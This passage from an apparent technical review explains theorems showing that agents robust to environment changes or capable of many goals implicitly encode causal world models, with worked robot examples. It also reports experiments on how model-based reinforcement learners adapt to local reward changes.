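
A policy doesn't need a model of its environment to withstand changes that leave the best action the same. But one theorem shows that if an agent can handle a wide range of changes that alter the best action, an observer can reconstruct a causal model of the environment from the agent's choices. A similar theorem applies to policies that can pursue many complex goals. Neither theorem guarantees that an agent updates its model after a change, and in experiments several learners with explicit models failed to update them.

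The corridor robot that always issues "right" shows that robustness does not require a model. Its policy is optimal for every slip rate below 0.5, so nobody could work out the slip rate from its choices.

### Choosing well after many known changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied an agent that makes observations and then a single decision. The agent's utility depends on the decision and on variables in the environment, which the decision can't affect. A program that labels medical images is an example, since its label doesn't change the patient.

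The theorem covers *local interventions*, which replace the value v of a variable with f(v), regardless of the values of other variables. An intervention can fix a variable, add a constant to it or flip it, and several interventions can be mixed at random. The agent receives a description of each change. Its *regret* is the gap between its expected utility and that of the best policy for the changed environment, and the theorem assumes this gap never exceeds δ.

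For almost all tasks of this kind, an observer who knows the utility function and the agent's choice after every intervention can reconstruct a causal model, which specifies which variables influence which others and with what probabilities. The reconstruction is exact if the regret is zero. For small δ, its error grows in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links. The theorem excludes tasks where one policy is best in every environment. For example, "always right" is the best policy for all slip rates below 0.5.

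In a small example of the reconstruction, a delivery robot chooses each morning between a hallway and a detour without seeing the hallway floor. The hallway is worth 1 if the floor is dry and 0 if slippery, and the detour is always worth 0.6. Mopping makes the floor slippery 80% of the time, but the observer doesn't know this.

1. The observer tells the robot that a cleaner will mop with probability q, and that otherwise somebody will dry the floor completely.
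2. The hallway is now worth 1 − 0.8q on average, so the best choice switches from the hallway to the detour at q = 0.5.
3. The observer sees the switch at 0.5 and solves 1 − 0.5x = 0.6. The answer, x = 0.8, is the probability that mopping makes the floor slippery.

The observer can then find out how often an unmopped floor is slippery. This time, nobody mops with probability q, and otherwise somebody oils the floor. If the robot starts to prefer the hallway at q = 2/3, an unmopped floor is worth 0.6/(2/3) = 0.9, so it is slippery 10% of the time. Since 80% and 10% differ, mopping must affect how often the floor is slippery.

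The observer's estimate is less precise if the robot is imperfect. A robot with a regret of up to 0.05 could switch anywhere between q = 0.44 and q = 0.56, so the observer could only conclude that mopping makes the floor slippery between 71% and 91% of the time.

This theorem doesn't cover a robot whose moves change its own position. Richens and Everitt expected that it could be extended, and according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it to sequential decisions in 2025. The theorem also doesn't cover interventions that alter the agent's decision itself, so it excludes a swap of action labels unless the mapping from labels to effects counts as a variable in the environment.

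### What choices between goals reveal

The second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), concerns goal-conditioned policies directly, but in a single environment that doesn't change. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent observes them fully and can get from any state to any other. The corridor's pit breaks the last condition, so suppose a wall replaces it and reaching cell 6 no longer ends the episode.

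A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between sequences. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The theorem assumes that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

Suppose an observer wants to know how often "right" in cell 3 leads to cell 4. The observer gives the robot a goal that requires it to issue "right" in cell 3 ten times, returning there after each attempt. The robot's first action commits it to one of two outcomes, either that at most r of the moves reach cell 4 or that more than r do, and it satisfies the goal if that outcome occurs.

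| r | Chance that at most r moves work, normal labels | Same chance, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.1% | 35% |
| 1 | under 0.1% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.2% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 9 | 65% | over 99.9% |

With normal labels, the best choice is "more than r" up to r = 8 and "at most r" from r = 9 on. The switch occurs at the median number of successes, so the observer can estimate that "right" works about nine times in ten. Even an imperfect robot has to switch at r = 9 if it always achieves at least 60% of the best possible success rate, because the worse option there is only 54% as likely to succeed as the better one.

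More trials give a more precise estimate. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in an estimated transition probability p is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each trial adds two subgoals, so the ten-trial goal has a depth of 21. If p = 0.9 and the agent is optimal, the estimate of p is off by at most 9.5 percentage points at that depth and 4.2 at a depth of 101. The 4.2-point limit also holds for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, if it does so for goals up to a depth of 1,001.

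If the agent is only good at goals it must achieve on the next step, its policy reveals nothing definite about the transition probabilities. It only needs to choose the command most likely to work, and that command is "right" whether it works 90% or 60% of the time.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. But the average error in the reconstructed probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. The theorem therefore seems to hold approximately for some agents that break its assumptions. It shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

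### A model of the old environment

After "left" and "right" are swapped, the frozen robot gives the same answers as before. It still switches at r = 9, although the table shows that it should now switch at r = 1. An observer who recovers a model from the robot's policy will conclude that "right" works 90% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. Richens and colleagues suggest using recovered models to debug agents. Comparing the recovered probability with recorded moves would reveal this error.

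To do well both before and after the swap, the robot would need a description of the change or a memory of recent moves.

An agent needs less knowledge to achieve many goals in one environment than to cope with changes to that environment. Suppose a warning sign and a slippery floor always appear together. A robot can plan perfectly in that environment without knowing whether the sign causes the slipperiness. But if somebody removes the sign, the robot needs to know that the floor is still slippery. Richens and colleagues point out that transition probabilities generally aren't enough to determine whether one variable causes another when both change at the same moment.

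An agent has a harder problem if it has to detect a change than if it receives a description of it. In the corridor with the pit, for example, a robot that starts in cell 1 succeeds 89% of the time if it knows the labelling but only 44% if it has to find out. Richens and Everitt deliberately studied agents that receive a description, because any knowledge these agents need is also necessary for agents that don't receive one. A description isn't always enough, since the language-model agents of Singh and colleagues did worse after the change than before it even when they knew about it in advance.

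Yamin and colleagues worked out what an agent must remember when it isn't told which dynamics apply. Suppose two environments require different commands at the same junction, and a near-optimal agent always reaches it. A wrong command there lowers the expected return, measured from the start, by 0.45. If the agent's total loss is at most 0.045 in each environment, it can choose wrongly at most 10% of the time. Its choice depends only on its memory and its goal, so its memory must differ between the environments. An observer who read that memory at the junction could identify the environment at least 90% of the time.

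This theorem compares the agent with one that knows the dynamics from the start, a standard that is sometimes impossible to meet. A robot that starts next to the pit has the same memory in both environments when it issues its first command, so no policy can be near-optimal in both.

The memory also doesn't have to contain a full model. For swapped labels, one bit is enough. Yamin and colleagues proved that an observer can reconstruct the local dynamics from the memory only if the memory can also be used to predict the values of a rich set of additional goals. The belief encoders described earlier are one way to learn such a memory. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) instead has the agent maintain an explicit belief about both its state and its environment. The paper shows that the value function keeps the mathematical form that standard planning methods for partial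 observation rely on.

### Learners that have a model but don't update it properly

Some reinforcement learners have an explicit model and keep learning while they act, so they should be able to adapt. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test of this called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, and the agent is not told when the task changes.

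1. The agent trains everywhere, with a reward of 4 at T1 and 2 at T2. From most places, it should go to T1.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent now trains only in a small zone around T1, which it can't leave.
3. The agent trains everywhere again, with the new rewards. Tests start about halfway between the end points.

An ideal learner goes to T2 as soon as the third phase begins, because it only has to combine the new reward with what it already knows about the rest of the environment. *LoCA regret* measures how much extra training a learner needs, with each step weighted by the share of test episodes that still fail. These are the results in a small grid world.

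| Learner | LoCA regret, in thousands of steps |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, no model | 39.5 |
| Sarsa(λ), no model | 14.9 |
| One-step model, full replanning | 0 |
| One-step model, updates only the current state's value | 1.7 |
| Two-step model | 24.9 |
| Five-step model | 34.8 |

The models that predict several steps ahead do badly because their predictions assume that the agent will keep following its old policy. Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, a deep-learning system that had set records on Atari games, on a task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. Its best regret was 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), which learns without a model. MuZero therefore adapted faster than Sarsa(λ), but its performance was still not close to ideal.

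Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test so that a learner passes if it earns close to the best possible return from all starting points in both phases. In a grid world where a quarter of moves went in a random direction, three model-based learners did equally well in the first phase, but only one adapted in the second. It had a one-step model and updated the values of randomly chosen states, so what it learned about T1 could affect the values of states it no longer visited. The other two ended up moving back and forth and earned less than Sarsa(λ), which kept going to T1 for a reward of 1.

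Wan and colleagues then tested two deep-learning systems, PlaNet and DreamerV2, on controlling a simulated two-jointed arm from camera images, and neither adapted to the change. When DreamerV2 kept all its old data, its model continued to overestimate the reward at T1. When the researchers cleared the data at the moment of the change, the model learned the correct reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. Clearing the data at that moment requires knowing when the task changed, and DreamerV2 failed to adapt even with that help.

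A simpler learner, Wan and colleagues' modified version of an older method called linear Dyna, did adapt. Its model represents each situation with a few features that few other situations share, so learning about one place hardly disturbs what it has learned about another. On the hill-climbing task, it came close to the best possible return in the second phase, even when the car's motion was random, while a version with neural networks did not.

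These experiments changed a reward but not the dynamics, so they are only indirect evidence about ice or dead motors. The same problems should still arise when the dynamics change. Old moves would outweigh new ones after labels swap mid-episode, as in the earlier example, and a robot that keeps a separate estimate for each cell would have to correct every estimate.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes forgetting old data only locally, which could remove outdated data without erasing the rest. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) introduces a harder version of the test in which the transition dynamics also change, so it would more directly measure how learners handle a dynamics shift.

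### How far the theorems apply to real agents

Richens and colleagues assume a minimum success rate on every goal, which real agents rarely achieve. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces it with an average over the test goals and also allows the agent to act randomly. With one choice of constants, the average error in the reconstructed probabilities is at most about

1.7/√N + 1.5·δ̄,

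where N is the number of trials in each goal and δ̄ is the average failure rate relative to the best possible policy. (A further term shrinks as 1/N.) Unlike the earlier bound, this one doesn't approach zero as the goals get deeper, because the second term stays the same.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the worst-case theorem to agents that act randomly, provided δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, even though its choices provide no information about the environment.

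Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The observer can ask the corridor robot to choose between "right" working r times in a row and "right" failing once. At a slip rate of 0.1, the first option is more likely up to r = 21 and the second from r = 22. This switch alone places the success rate of "right" between 89.7% and 90.1%. But this inference requires a nearly perfect agent, since at r = 22 the two options have success probabilities of 9.8% and 10%.

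Cifuentes himself raises a more serious objection, that these goals have no time limit. After the first choice, the agent can move at random, because it will eventually return to the right cell often enough to complete the trials. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions while navigating very badly. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. His extension to partial observation has a similar weakness, because it defines goals by the true state, so an agent can reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying dynamics at all.

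Most of the goal-conditioned policies in the earlier sections receive a single place or object arrangement as their goal, so their choices reveal much less. If the corridor robot chooses the corridor with the pit over a side passage that works 95% of the time, we learn only that the slip rate is below about 0.27. Side passages with other success rates would give other limits, and correct choices among many of them would reveal the slip rate precisely. Nayebi points out that, in general, no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test. For example, a robot that has never had a reason to cross the balcony can do everything else very well without containing any information about the ice there.
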